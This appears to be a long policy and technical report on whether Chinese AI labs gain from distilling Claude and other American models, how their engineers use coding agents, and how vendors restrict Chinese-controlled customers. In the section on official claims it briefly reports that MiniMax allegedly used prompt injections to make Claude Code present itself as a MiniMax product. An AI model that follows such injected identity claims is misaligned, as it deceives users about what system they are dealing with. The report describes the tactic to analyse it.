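For the large model, the advantage of training on a teacher's examples disappears in mathematics and reverses in science, but remains large in programming. So a lab with a strong base model may gain little from a teacher in one subject and a lot in another. The 25-point gap on AIME in the 32-billion-parameter experiment is therefore a poor guide to what Moonshot or Alibaba would gain.

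The experiment's conditions also favoured distillation, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could see all its reasoning. A version of R1 from partway through training wrote about 600,000 of the examples. DeepSeek had it answer each question several times and kept only the correct, readable answers. Most of the other examples came from the data used to train V3. A lab that distils Claude can filter answers in the same way, but it can't see the full reasoning and has to avoid detection.

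### Strong models that teach badly

Several experiments have found that the best model is not always the best teacher, so losing access to American frontier models would not necessarily set back every Chinese model trained on their answers.

The largest study, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), involved Stanford, the University of Washington and many other institutions, and ran more than 1,000 controlled trials on a student model with 7 billion parameters. The student improved more when trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than on answers from DeepSeek's R1, although R1 beats QwQ by 23 points on one science and mathematics test and by 8 or 9 on two others. The student's average score was 1.9 points higher when QwQ rather than R1 answered the coding questions in the training data, and 2.6 points higher when QwQ answered the mathematics questions.

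The choice of questions had a much larger effect. When R1 provided all the answers, the student trained on the best source of coding questions averaged 17.2 points more than the one trained on the worst. The project's final model, OpenThinker3-7B, learned from 1.2 million examples and averaged 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's own student of the same size. Both models had only SFT. A lab can therefore gain a lot by improving its questions and collecting more answers, without finding a better teacher.

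#### Claude as a teacher of coding agents

Agentic coding, allegedly the skill Chinese labs wanted most from Claude, is very different from a 7-billion-parameter student solving exam questions. In June 2026, researchers from Huawei, the University of Hong Kong and Nanyang Technological University published a closer test, *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues). They collected about 8,100 tasks that four models had all solved by typing commands into a computer. They then trained the same Qwen3 students on each model's records and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of similar work.

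| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion | Teacher's actions that followed a relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 2.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 8.6 | 19.5 | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 13.4% |

Claude was by far the best at the tasks, but its answers were the least useful for training student models. The researchers' explanation is that DeepSeek-V3.2 often looked at a file before changing it, while Claude made the change immediately, so Claude's students saw the right action without seeing how to find it. To test this, the researchers let a student read DeepSeek's checking steps but did not train it to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6 to 13.8.

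Claude can still be useful as a teacher. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that all four models could solve, which removed the hard ones, where Claude's greater ability would be most valuable. Claude's bad habit was also easy to change. When the researchers told it to inspect everything first, its larger student's score rose from about 15% to 19.5%, almost level with that of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's students also depended on an American model, because Claude Opus 4.6 had written their training tasks from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

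The value of a stronger teacher may also depend on the amount of data. In the *SERA* experiments, the older GLM-4.5-Air was as good a teacher as its stronger successor, GLM-4.6, until the training set became large and GLM-4.5-Air's students stopped improving. The published comparisons used at most about 25,000 records, whereas Anthropic alleges that some Chinese labs collected millions of exchanges. If the pattern continues at that scale, small experiments understate the value of a strong teacher. Shen and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a much worse teacher than GLM-4.5-Air despite similar scores on SWE-bench. They suspect that GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning was part of the reason.

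#### Students that are already good

Training on another model's answers may be more likely to harm a strong student model than a weak one, which can learn from almost any competent example. *SWE-OPD* (November 2026) reports that fine-tuning on a stronger model's coding records lowered a student's scores on three benchmarks by 3.1, 1.4 and 2.5 points. Before fine-tuning, the student could solve about 58% of the problems on the first benchmark.

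The researchers had kept the teacher's failed and unfinished attempts, and they expect that removing these would recover part of the loss. In *SERA*, however, training on unchecked records worked as well as training on checked ones. A likely reason is that the *SERA* student started with less skill as a coding agent, so it could learn how to find its way around a codebase even from failed attempts.

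*SWE-OPD* proposes a method that avoids part of the problem. The student makes its own attempts, and the teacher scores each token the student writes. This requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which a lab can compute if it owns the teacher or can download it, but cannot get from an API that returns only text. Chinese labs can use this method with GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek as the teacher, but not with Claude. As the method spreads, a Chinese model with public parameters may become more useful for training than a better American model available only through an API.

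### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

None of these experiments measures how much computing a lab saves by training on a rival's answers. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed from three pieces of evidence that the saving is several-fold but probably not tenfold.

Models trained on R1's answers reached scores on GPQA Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training compute, and scores on mathematics that would have taken a hundred times more or above. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people shown answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred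 GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

The three savings are hard to combine because they concern different quantities (pre-training compute, training tokens and parameters). Epoch AI acknowledges this and calls some of the evidence "shoddy". Its broader standard requires a student to keep about 95% of the original model's performance across many subjects. R1's students meet that standard in only one of the subjects in the table above. On MATH-500, the Qwen student with 7 billion parameters keeps 95% of R1's score with about a fifth of the 37 billion parameters that R1 uses for each token. On GPQA Diamond, even the Qwen student with 32 billion parameters keeps only 87%, although it uses almost as many parameters for each token as R1. A lab that wants a good all-round model would save much less than the mathematics result suggests.

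Epoch AI also weakens its own case by mistakenly saying in a note that R1's students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which would make them a poor guide to distillation through an API. The R1 paper describes plain fine-tuning on text, so the experiment is more relevant than Epoch AI supposed. The mini models do have this problem, because OpenAI owns their teachers and can use all the teachers' probabilities.

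#### What distillation leaves to pay for

Cheaper training helps a lab catch up with a richer rival only if the rival can't make the same saving. American labs also distil their own large models, but they have to pay to build the teacher model first, while a Chinese lab that queries Claude does not.

The way MiniMax and Z.ai use their computing power suggests that the gain from training on another model's answers has limits. According to Epoch AI, both companies used much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models. Epoch AI argues from this that the two companies still have to do research despite copying rivals' ideas, and the same is true of copying rivals' outputs. If Claude's answers could replace research, these companies would have little reason to devote so much computing power to it. Some of the experiments may be about distillation itself, since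 it takes many trials to work out which of a teacher model's answers help and which do harm.

Suppose final training takes a third of a lab's computing and experiments take the rest. If distillation cut the computing needed for final training to a fifth, the lab's total would fall by only about 27%. To reduce the total several-fold, distillation would also have to make the experiments unnecessary, and the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai do not suggest that it has.

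Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on benchmarks but less well elsewhere, just as OpenAI's mini models tend to do less well on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Its estimate is best understood as a reasonable guess about what a lab could save in favourable subjects, but it is too uncertain to support any claim about how many months of progress Chinese labs gained from Claude or GPT.

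### Whether the teacher or the practice makes the model

The disagreement about distillation is mostly about what produces the gains in post-training. The three US agencies mainly credit the American teacher models, while sceptics such as Lambert mainly credit the labs' own reinforcement learning.

#### RL cannot start from nothing

The agencies have published no technical argument for their view, but there is a good one. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Training then depends on how far that reward is from the group's average:

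$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The denominator is the standard deviation, which only adjusts the scale. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 tries will contain a success, so the lab wastes nearly all its computing. If a few thousand examples from Claude raise the success rate to 5%, 56% of the groups will contain a success. The examples have made RL 35 times more productive, but a benchmark run just after SFT would show a gain of less than five percentage points.

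DeepSeek had this problem too. Guo and colleagues write that their early attempts at RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that RL worked only once they moved to larger models. The problem should be worse for coding agents, because a task that takes dozens of correct steps in a row is very hard to complete by luck.

#### The start can come from elsewhere

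The sceptics' best answer is that this argument doesn't require an American teacher. V3-Base could solve 15.6% of AIME problems before RL began, which was plenty to learn from. If a model succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, a lab can make 1,000 attempts at each question instead of 16, which gives it a 63% chance of finding at least one correct solution. Training the model on its own correct solutions and repeating the process works, but it takes a lot of computing. A lab can also use an open-weight model as the teacher, or pay people to write the first examples.

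There is also good evidence that RL further improves a model already trained on a teacher's answers. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 42.9 across the twelve tests used by Guha and colleagues. Two other teams trained it further with RL, and the resulting models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9 and 51.6. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers extended an RL run on a larger model from 750 steps to 2,300 and stopped when they ran out of compute, while the scores were still improving. The same report calls SFT on reasoning examples especially valuable for smaller models, which agrees with DeepSeek's results.

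The comparison of small models favours RL less clearly than this suggests. OpenThinker3-7B, trained without RL, averaged 55.3, more than either of the models trained with it, so for a small model, better training examples helped at least as much as RL.

Distillation can cost less or more than RL, depending on how a lab produces the teacher's records. Shen and colleagues report that their method produced an agent that matched one trained with RL, at a 26th of the cost. But an older method that also used a teacher cost 57 times as much as theirs, more than twice as much as RL. To save money through distillation, a lab needs an inexpensive way to produce good records, and finding one is a research problem.

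Distillation helps least when a lab wants to overtake the leading models. Shen and colleagues found that students could slightly exceed their teachers, but they describe a student's performance as largely bounded by its teacher's and think RL may be the only way forward at the frontier. Lambert gives a partial counterexample in Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of Sonnet's success to distillation from Opus models inside the company. However, Anthropic could choose any internal version of Opus as the teacher and see all of its output, while a Chinese lab can do neither.

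#### API queries as a substitute for chips

Lambert, himself a sceptic, gives the strongest reply to the other sceptics. He points to Chinese labs' shortage of chips and describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute". His own team used millions of GPU hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits, to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3.

DeepSeek reports that it used 5,000 GPU hours to create the fine-tuning data for R1 and 142,000 for the RL runs that produced R1-Zero and R1. Generating the data through another model's API could have saved DeepSeek the 5,000 hours, about 3% of the total, but not the hours spent on RL.

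The volumes that Anthropic reported are much larger. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, producing the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax would take about 175,000 to 465,000 GPU hours, or two to five weeks on the 512 chips that DeepSeek used for R1. This is more than all of R1's post-training took, so the queries could be a real help to a company short of chips. The computing saved is probably less, because Claude only read much of that text, which takes less computing than writing it. A lab with a few thousand chips could also supply this one-off amount itself.

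A lab that did this work on its own chips would get answers from its own model instead of Claude. That probably matters very little for mathematics, where Chinese models are strong and a program can check the answers. But for long software tasks in 2025 and early 2026, when Claude was clearly ahead, a lab would have needed many more attempts with a weaker model to get as many good examples.

The evidence therefore favours the sceptics on the main question, but distillation can be decisive for a small model, or for a large one in a skill it has barely begun to learn. When a large model already succeeds fairly often, RL can produce most of the improvement, and using a teacher mainly saves time and chips. The best Chinese models are large, and their makers are good at RL, so "critical core" probably doesn't describe what they get from Claude, though for a while it may have been closer to the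 truth for agentic coding than for anything else.

### The experiment nobody has published

No public experiment compares a frontier Chinese model trained on American models' answers against the same model trained without them. The studies above use small students, open-weight teachers or a lab's own data. Most of them also measure the student straight after SFT, which can misrepresent the gain. The early version of R1 scored only 59.0 on AIME after training on its first examples, which would have made the examples look like a mistake, but it reached 74.0 after RL.

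A proper test would train three versions of one large base model. The first would learn from Claude's answers and the second from those of the best open-weight Chinese model. The third would have no teacher but would get extra computing power to find its own examples. All three would then go through the same RL before being compared. The gap between the first two would be the most useful result for governments, because it would estimate how much a Chinese lab loses if it has to replace Claude with the best teacher it can download.

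A large lab could afford to run this test. All of R1's post-training cost $294,000 at rental prices, although RL runs have become much larger since. But the labs best placed to run the test have little reason to publish the results. If Moonshot published a finding that Claude's answers helped a great deal, it would be admitting to a breach of Anthropic's terms and supporting the case for sanctions. Anthropic could run the test using an open-weight Chinese base model and its own records, but a small effect would undermine what it has told Congress.

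Even the version trained without a teacher would have learned from text on the web written by GPT and Claude, so the experiment could measure only how much a lab gains by collecting more of their output.

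## Coding agents and research assistance inside Chinese labs

Fixing a bug with Claude Code leaves no trace of Claude in the finished model, so tests for distillation can't show how much Chinese labs rely on American coding agents. Distillation is by far the best documented of the three uses, and almost nothing is public about research assistance. The table grades the main evidence on how Chinese companies use these tools and what rules they set for them.

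| Reported use or rule | Kind of evidence | Who it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal software | Official claim | Three US agencies |
| Companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers | Official claim | Three US agencies |
| Researchers at several labs build with Claude | First-hand report | Visitors in spring 2026 |
| A Moonshot engineer switched to Claude Code | First-hand report | A visitor who met the engineer |
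| ByteDance's international divisions can use Cursor, an American coding tool | First-hand report | A former ByteDance researcher |
| ByteDance told staff to stop using Cursor | Company statement | A leaked internal memo |
| Alibaba banned Claude Code | First-hand report | Unnamed insiders |
| Alibaba's programmers had often used Claude Code | Anecdote | An outside expert |

### The official claims

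The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that MiniMax used Claude Code to generate, analyse and refine code for its own software, but they give no figures or evidence. The claim is plausible because Anthropic says MiniMax's requests concentrated on agentic coding, and ordinary software work would produce such requests.

The agencies add that MiniMax used prompt injections (instructions slipped into the text a model reads) to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. An engineer who only wanted to fix a bug would have no reason to care what the tool calls itself. The injections would make more sense if MiniMax was running Claude inside one of its products, or if it was saving Claude's answers as training data and wanted its own model to learn the right name. Some of the alleged coding work may therefore also have been distillation.

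Bulk subscriptions are similarly ambiguous. API customers pay for every token, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for use up to a limit. Few people reach the limit every day, so a team that shares accounts gets more for its money. The agencies describe this as a way to make distillation cheaper, but it would also save money for engineers writing software.

They advise American companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and enterprise-scale traffic. An engineering team on shared accounts could show all three signs, so Anthropic can't use them to tell distillation from programming. Programming can also lead to distillation, because a coding session leaves a record of commands, errors and corrections that a lab can keep and later use to train a model.

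### What visitors and a former employee describe

Lambert's account in Interconnects covers people at Moonshot, Z.ai, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team and Ant Group's Ling team. All of them built with Claude, but surprisingly few mentioned OpenAI's Codex. A cut-off by Anthropic alone would have disrupted most of them that spring, although some could have moved to Codex.

In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told Shao that two to four communications or operations staff typically sat in on the meetings. The researchers evidently didn't regard their use of Claude as much of a secret. But Lambert left before the group visited MiniMax, so he can't confirm what the agencies say about that company.

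In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes meeting three senior Moonshot researchers on 26 April 2026, including the head of reinforcement learning. They said they used a mixture of coding agents. One had switched to Claude Code after Moonshot launched Kimi K2, preferring a competitor's product even though Moonshot had a capable model of its own. This researcher now tells an agent what to write and said of the resulting code, "I won't even read it".

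Anthropic's case against Moonshot rests partly on matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. If senior researchers were using Claude Code for everyday programming, some of the matches may have come from that. Colville's notes are not detailed enough to show how many. They cover a one-hour meeting and do not record which researcher said what, and Colville warns that Moonshot was trying to charm its visitors. Lambert and Colville travelled with the same group, and Lingua Sinica's account also comes from a member of that group, apparently Colville, so these reports are not independent of one another.

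Zhang Chi spent about a year working on mathematics and coding at Seed, ByteDance's AI division, before moving to Peking University. In *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, an April 2026 podcast from Into Asia, Zhang doubted that everyone in Chinese AI used Claude Code but agreed that basically all of them used some kind of American agent.

Zhang also said ByteDance's international divisions could use Cursor, which can run Claude, and so could legally use it to write part of a future ByteDance model. But Anthropic's rules also exclude Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Zhang was describing what ByteDance allows, which is weaker evidence than a firsthand account of colleagues doing it.

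### What a coding agent does for an AI lab

At an AI lab, much of a coding agent's work is on training software and the data pipelines that collect text, remove duplicates and discard bad documents. For example, an engineer might ask the agent to make a data filter run twice as fast. Zhang said that once a company has built its training frameworks, the main job left is getting the data clean enough. That takes many small programs whose output is fairly easy to check, so agents should be well suited to writing them.

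Agents can also help build environments for reinforcement learning (RL) by writing the tasks, the software the model works in and the programs that check its results. This is research assistance rather than distillation. Chinese labs also have American sources of such help besides Claude. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, written later in 2026, Lambert reports hearing that American data companies had begun selling to Chinese labs, possibly offering the same environments that American labs buy.

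Agents could be even more valuable for writing chip-specific software. A model runs on a chip through kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices, and a badly written kernel leaves much of the chip idle. Zhang said Seed had Chinese chips, but that teams in a hurry probably didn't use them because getting full use out of them was so hard. An agent can try hundreds of versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. If Claude is good at this on Huawei's chips, an American model could make Chinese labs less dependent on American hardware. This is only a possibility, since none of the visitors mentions seeing it.

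The clearest example of research assistance comes from one of Zhang's students, who had an agent called OpenClaw monitor training runs. When a run stalled, the agent stopped it, looked for the bug and restarted it. Zhang's group was considering having an agent check on training about every half hour overnight. This could save a lab short of chips a lot of computing time. If a run on 512 chips stalls for eight hours, the lab loses about 4,100 GPU hours, nearly as much as DeepSeek used to create the fine-tuning data for R1. But this was university research, and Zhang does not say whether the agent ran on an American model.

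### Why a lab might hold back

Claude Code has to send parts of a lab's code to Anthropic to work. Each request can include files, error messages and instructions, and over several months these could reveal how the lab builds its models and which experiments failed. Anthropic was able to match MiniMax's requests to MiniMax's product roadmap, which shows how much a provider can learn from traffic.

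Developers found that Claude Code also inspected users' time zone and proxy settings and inserted subtle markers into the prompts it sent, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters story. An Anthropic employee called this an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. In July, China's National Vulnerability Database, a government body, described it as a back door, according to The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*. The database urged organisations to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to patched ones, which would let them keep using a product that Anthropic forbids them to use.

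By then Alibaba had gone further. *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026) cites an insider who said the company had classified Claude Code as high-risk software and would ban it from 10 July. *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that staff had to remove Claude models from company computers. This presumably means the software that connects to Claude, since Anthropic doesn't offer the models for download.

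Guo Tao, an AI expert interviewed by Chen, said Alibaba's programmers had frequently used Claude Code and that the company had encouraged both foreign and domestic AI tools. Guo thinks Alibaba feared that its research data could leak or be traced. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba is currently pushing forward with an internal plan* (2026), a short report from March, supports the claim that Alibaba encouraged outside tools. It describes a plan to reimburse employees who bought them for AI development, but names no source. If Alibaba carried out the plan, some of the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic counted between April and June may have come from engineers who had to disguise their accounts and were claiming Claude as a work expense.

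It is hard to tell how much the ban was about security. Alibaba imposed it soon after Anthropic had accused it of distillation, and told staff to use its own coding tool, Qoder. A year earlier, a memo from ByteDance's security department had said the company would phase out Cursor, Windsurf and similar tools from 30 June 2025 because of possible data leaks, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025). So concern about exposing code predates the dispute over Claude Code, although ByteDance also wanted staff to use its own tool, Trae. If Zhang is right that ByteDance's international divisions could still use Cursor in April 2026, the rule had exceptions.

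Labs also risk losing the tool. Chen reports that, since late June, many users in China had found their Claude accounts suspended without warning. This would be worst for teams that, like the Moonshot engineer, have stopped reading their agent's code. They would be left with software that nobody on the staff fully understands, although another agent could help them work it out.

American companies have related worries. Mann reports in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that Meta strictly limits how some of its AI engineers use Claude and Codex while they build in-house replacements. Meta fears depending too much on a competitor's output when making its own products, while Alibaba reportedly fears that a competitor will see its research.

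### Chinese substitutes

Chinese developers can now choose from several domestic tools. Most of the details below come from The Next Web. Qoder's user count is Alibaba's own figure, as reported by Chen.

| Tool | Company | Models | Reported use or features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae | ByteDance | Doubao and DeepSeek in the Chinese version | 1.6 million monthly users at the end of 2025 |
| Qoder | Alibaba | Users can connect their own choice | Over 5 million users by May 2026 |
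| CodeBuddy | Tencent | Hunyuan and DeepSeek | Supports more than 200 programming languages |
| ZCode | Z.ai | GLM-5.2, with an option to switch to OpenAI and Google models | Handles up to 1 million tokens of context |

Chinese coding tools do not always run Chinese models. Someone using ZCode can switch to an OpenAI model halfway through a project. The international version of Trae dropped Claude in November 2025 but continued to offer GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025). The number of people using Chinese tools is therefore a poor measure of how independent Chinese programmers have become from American models.

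The model matters more than the coding program that uses it. After Claude Code's source code leaked, one of Zhang's colleagues at a Beijing research institute made a modified version. Zhang said such a program could run on Qwen or DeepSeek but would be much less useful than with Claude.

In spring 2026 American models were still well ahead of Chinese ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 13 points higher than GLM-5 on the command-line tasks that Yang and colleagues used to compare teacher models. Zhang found Chinese models impractical for serious research. Lambert told Shao in May that open models did not yet work well enough in a tool like Claude Code, and that he would see by the end of the year whether they did.

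Lambert's opinion changed quickly. Weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, he regularly heard from AI researchers who still used it, partly because it was fast. Its successor, GLM-5.3, beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Lambert said this put it more or less at the frontier of agentic coding. He expects it to be narrower than the American models, and the main GLM models can't read images, so an engineer couldn't show one a chart of a failing training run. Even so, what visitors heard in April is weak evidence of what Chinese labs needed by the end of the summer.

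The Chinese models are also cheaper. Bank of America's analysts, cited by Fortune (2026), found that Kimi K3 was the most expensive Chinese model so far but still cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. ByteDance launched a coding agent for US$1.30 a month, according to The Star's *ByteDance unveils China's most affordable AI coding agent* (2025).

American companies sometimes choose Chinese models even though they can buy Claude freely. According to a separate Fortune article (2026), Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Kimi and GLM, and Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi. These examples suggest that Chinese models are good enough for much commercial software. Training a frontier model may involve harder problems, where a small difference in ability matters more.

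A lab that runs an open-weight coding model on its own servers keeps its code private but has to supply the chips. Colville notes that Moonshot limited access to K3 three days after announcing it because it was short of computing capacity. But Moonshot has a staff of about 400, so its own engineers would add little to the load from outside customers.

### How much speed is at stake

Two 2026 studies of programmers give a rough idea of how much coding agents help. Neither concerns Chinese AI labs or compares American agents with Chinese ones.

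*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them. Some of the increase may have come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a much smaller effect further along. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the result. If coding takes a share *f* of a project's time and an agent makes that part *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

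$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

A 180% increase means *k* is 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, *f* would have to be about 0.36, so the two figures fit a project in which coding takes a little over a third of the time and nothing else gets faster.

A Chinese lab that loses access to Claude Code can still use a Chinese agent, so it loses only the difference between the two. If the Chinese agent only doubles coding speed, the overall gain falls from 30% to 22%, and the lab finishes about 6% fewer projects in a given time. The loss could be smaller with a model as good as GLM-5.3 appears to be.

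Even 6% may be too high for a lab whose main constraint is chips, because writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run once it has started. Zhang said ByteDance could complete one full round of training in about half a year, while Google was rumoured to need three months, and he attributed the slow iteration largely to chips.

However, an agent can shorten the run itself by writing a better kernel, and can save chip time by restarting a stalled run. Counts of pull requests and releases don't include either gain. The calculation would also change if agents took over much of the research, because *f* would be far larger.

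The companies hold better data. Anthropic could report how much of the traffic it attributes to each lab came through Claude Code, and how many of those requests edited the lab's own software. The labs could count how much of their training code each agent wrote. Claude Code normally names Claude as co-author of the changes it saves, so outsiders could search for its name in the change history of the labs' public code. They would miss its use by engineers who turn this off, and most of the important code is private. Alibaba could measure the loss most directly by comparing the change in its AI engineers' output after 10 July with the change over the same period at a lab that kept using Claude.

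## Rules that bar Chinese-controlled customers, and the grey market around them

American AI companies' own terms do more than US law to keep Chinese developers from using Claude, GPT and Gemini. Anthropic's terms are the strictest, because since September 2025 they have also excluded firms outside China that Chinese companies control. OpenAI and Google still sell to some of those firms, and grey-market resellers serve many of the customers that the American companies turn away.

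### From location to ownership

The first rules restricted access by location. Each company lists the countries and regions it serves, and mainland China is not among them. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud limited use to supported countries, so the restriction already covered customers who bought Claude through Google.

OpenAI did not serve China either, but Chinese developers could still reach its models through the API until mid-2024. That June, it emailed them that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting on 9 July, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Chen's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* reported that the notice also covered Hong Kong. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* pointed out that no government had forced OpenAI to do this.

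Chinese companies offered OpenAI's customers incentives to switch. Baidu offered free migration to its Ernie models, with extra tokens to match each customer's previous use of OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, Alibaba Cloud offered 22 million free tokens and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered 50 million for its best model. Developers who lost their OpenAI accounts could also still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft continued to serve customers in Hong Kong and directed those on the mainland to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet.

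Identity checks followed in April 2025, when OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API to provide a government ID from a supported country. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to run hundreds of accounts. Anthropic began its own checks in April 2026 and may ask for an ID and a selfie, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. However, an ID doesn't show who owns the holder's employer.

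Anthropic addressed ownership in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025). It said companies from China and other restricted regions were still using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. It mainly argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the company operates and whatever its staff would prefer. It also warned that subsidiaries could distil Claude or build applications that end up serving China's military.

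These reasons apply much better to some customers than to others. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore is unlikely to help an army or train a frontier model, but the rule excludes it too. Such a broad rule is simpler to apply, because Anthropic does not have to judge what each customer intends, but it also loses more revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Anthropic had said that week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so it was giving up a few per cent.

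The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the rule also covers access through cloud services and that Anthropic was the first major American AI company to adopt such a rule. In July 2026 Anthropic said it was still the only frontier developer that explicitly refused to sell to companies controlled from restricted regions, as quoted in 新智元's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026).

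Some later reports mistook this rule for a new one. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that Anthropic would block organisations under Russian control from 12 November 2026. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the rule was a year old. The date came from Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), an annual revision that mostly clarified existing rules.

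### An 80% stake in a 60% stake

Anthropic's rule covers organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, including any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". It is not always clear how to measure indirect ownership.

Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. One way to measure the Beijing company's stake in the Singapore firm is to multiply the two:

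$$0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

The Beijing company would receive 48% of any profits the Singapore firm paid out through the chain. If "indirectly owned" means this share, the firm falls just below Anthropic's threshold. But the Beijing company can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the Singapore firm's other owners, so the Beijing company decides how the Singapore firm is run.

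Anthropic's text supports the second reading, under which the Singapore firm is barred from using Claude. The rule is based on control and gives the 50% threshold only as an example, so it can also bar a firm below that threshold. Anthropic's stated reasons also concern who can give orders to a subsidiary rather than who collects its dividends. The US Treasury applies similar logic in its sanctions. If a sanctioned company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the Treasury treats B as sanctioned too, although the sanctioned company's indirect stake in B is only 25%.

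The rule is vaguer when no owner has a majority. If the Beijing company owned 45% of the holding company instead of 80%, it might still have control through a right to appoint most of the directors, or it might be an ordinary investor with no say. Anthropic's announcement doesn't define which rights amount to control. A start-up with a large minority investor from China would have to ask Anthropic or guess whether the rule applies to it.

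The parent company's headquarters also matter more than the nationality of its shareholders. ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of it, but it is headquartered in Beijing, so Anthropic's rule still excludes its Singapore subsidiaries.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do about ownership

OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times in July 2026 that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of links to China's military. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales were legal because US export controls cover particular entities and places, and Singapore is not one of them. Washington had restricted a few of the newest models that summer but had no general ban on selling AI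 services to Chinese companies.

| Company | Sales in mainland China | Sales to Chinese-owned firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No, if a company from an unsupported region controls the firm; the rule includes cloud services |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, where it can enforce its safeguards |
| Google | No | Yes, in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong; its terms forbid distillation |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models through 21Vianet, as of 2024 | OpenAI's models on Azure in Hong Kong, as of 2024; no ownership rule that it has announced |

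OpenAI lets Chinese-owned firms use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and look for distillation, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). It defended this position by saying "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". The position has some merit, because a company can monitor a customer that signs a contract in its own name more easily than one that hides behind a reseller, and a firm that can buy access openly has less reason to hide.

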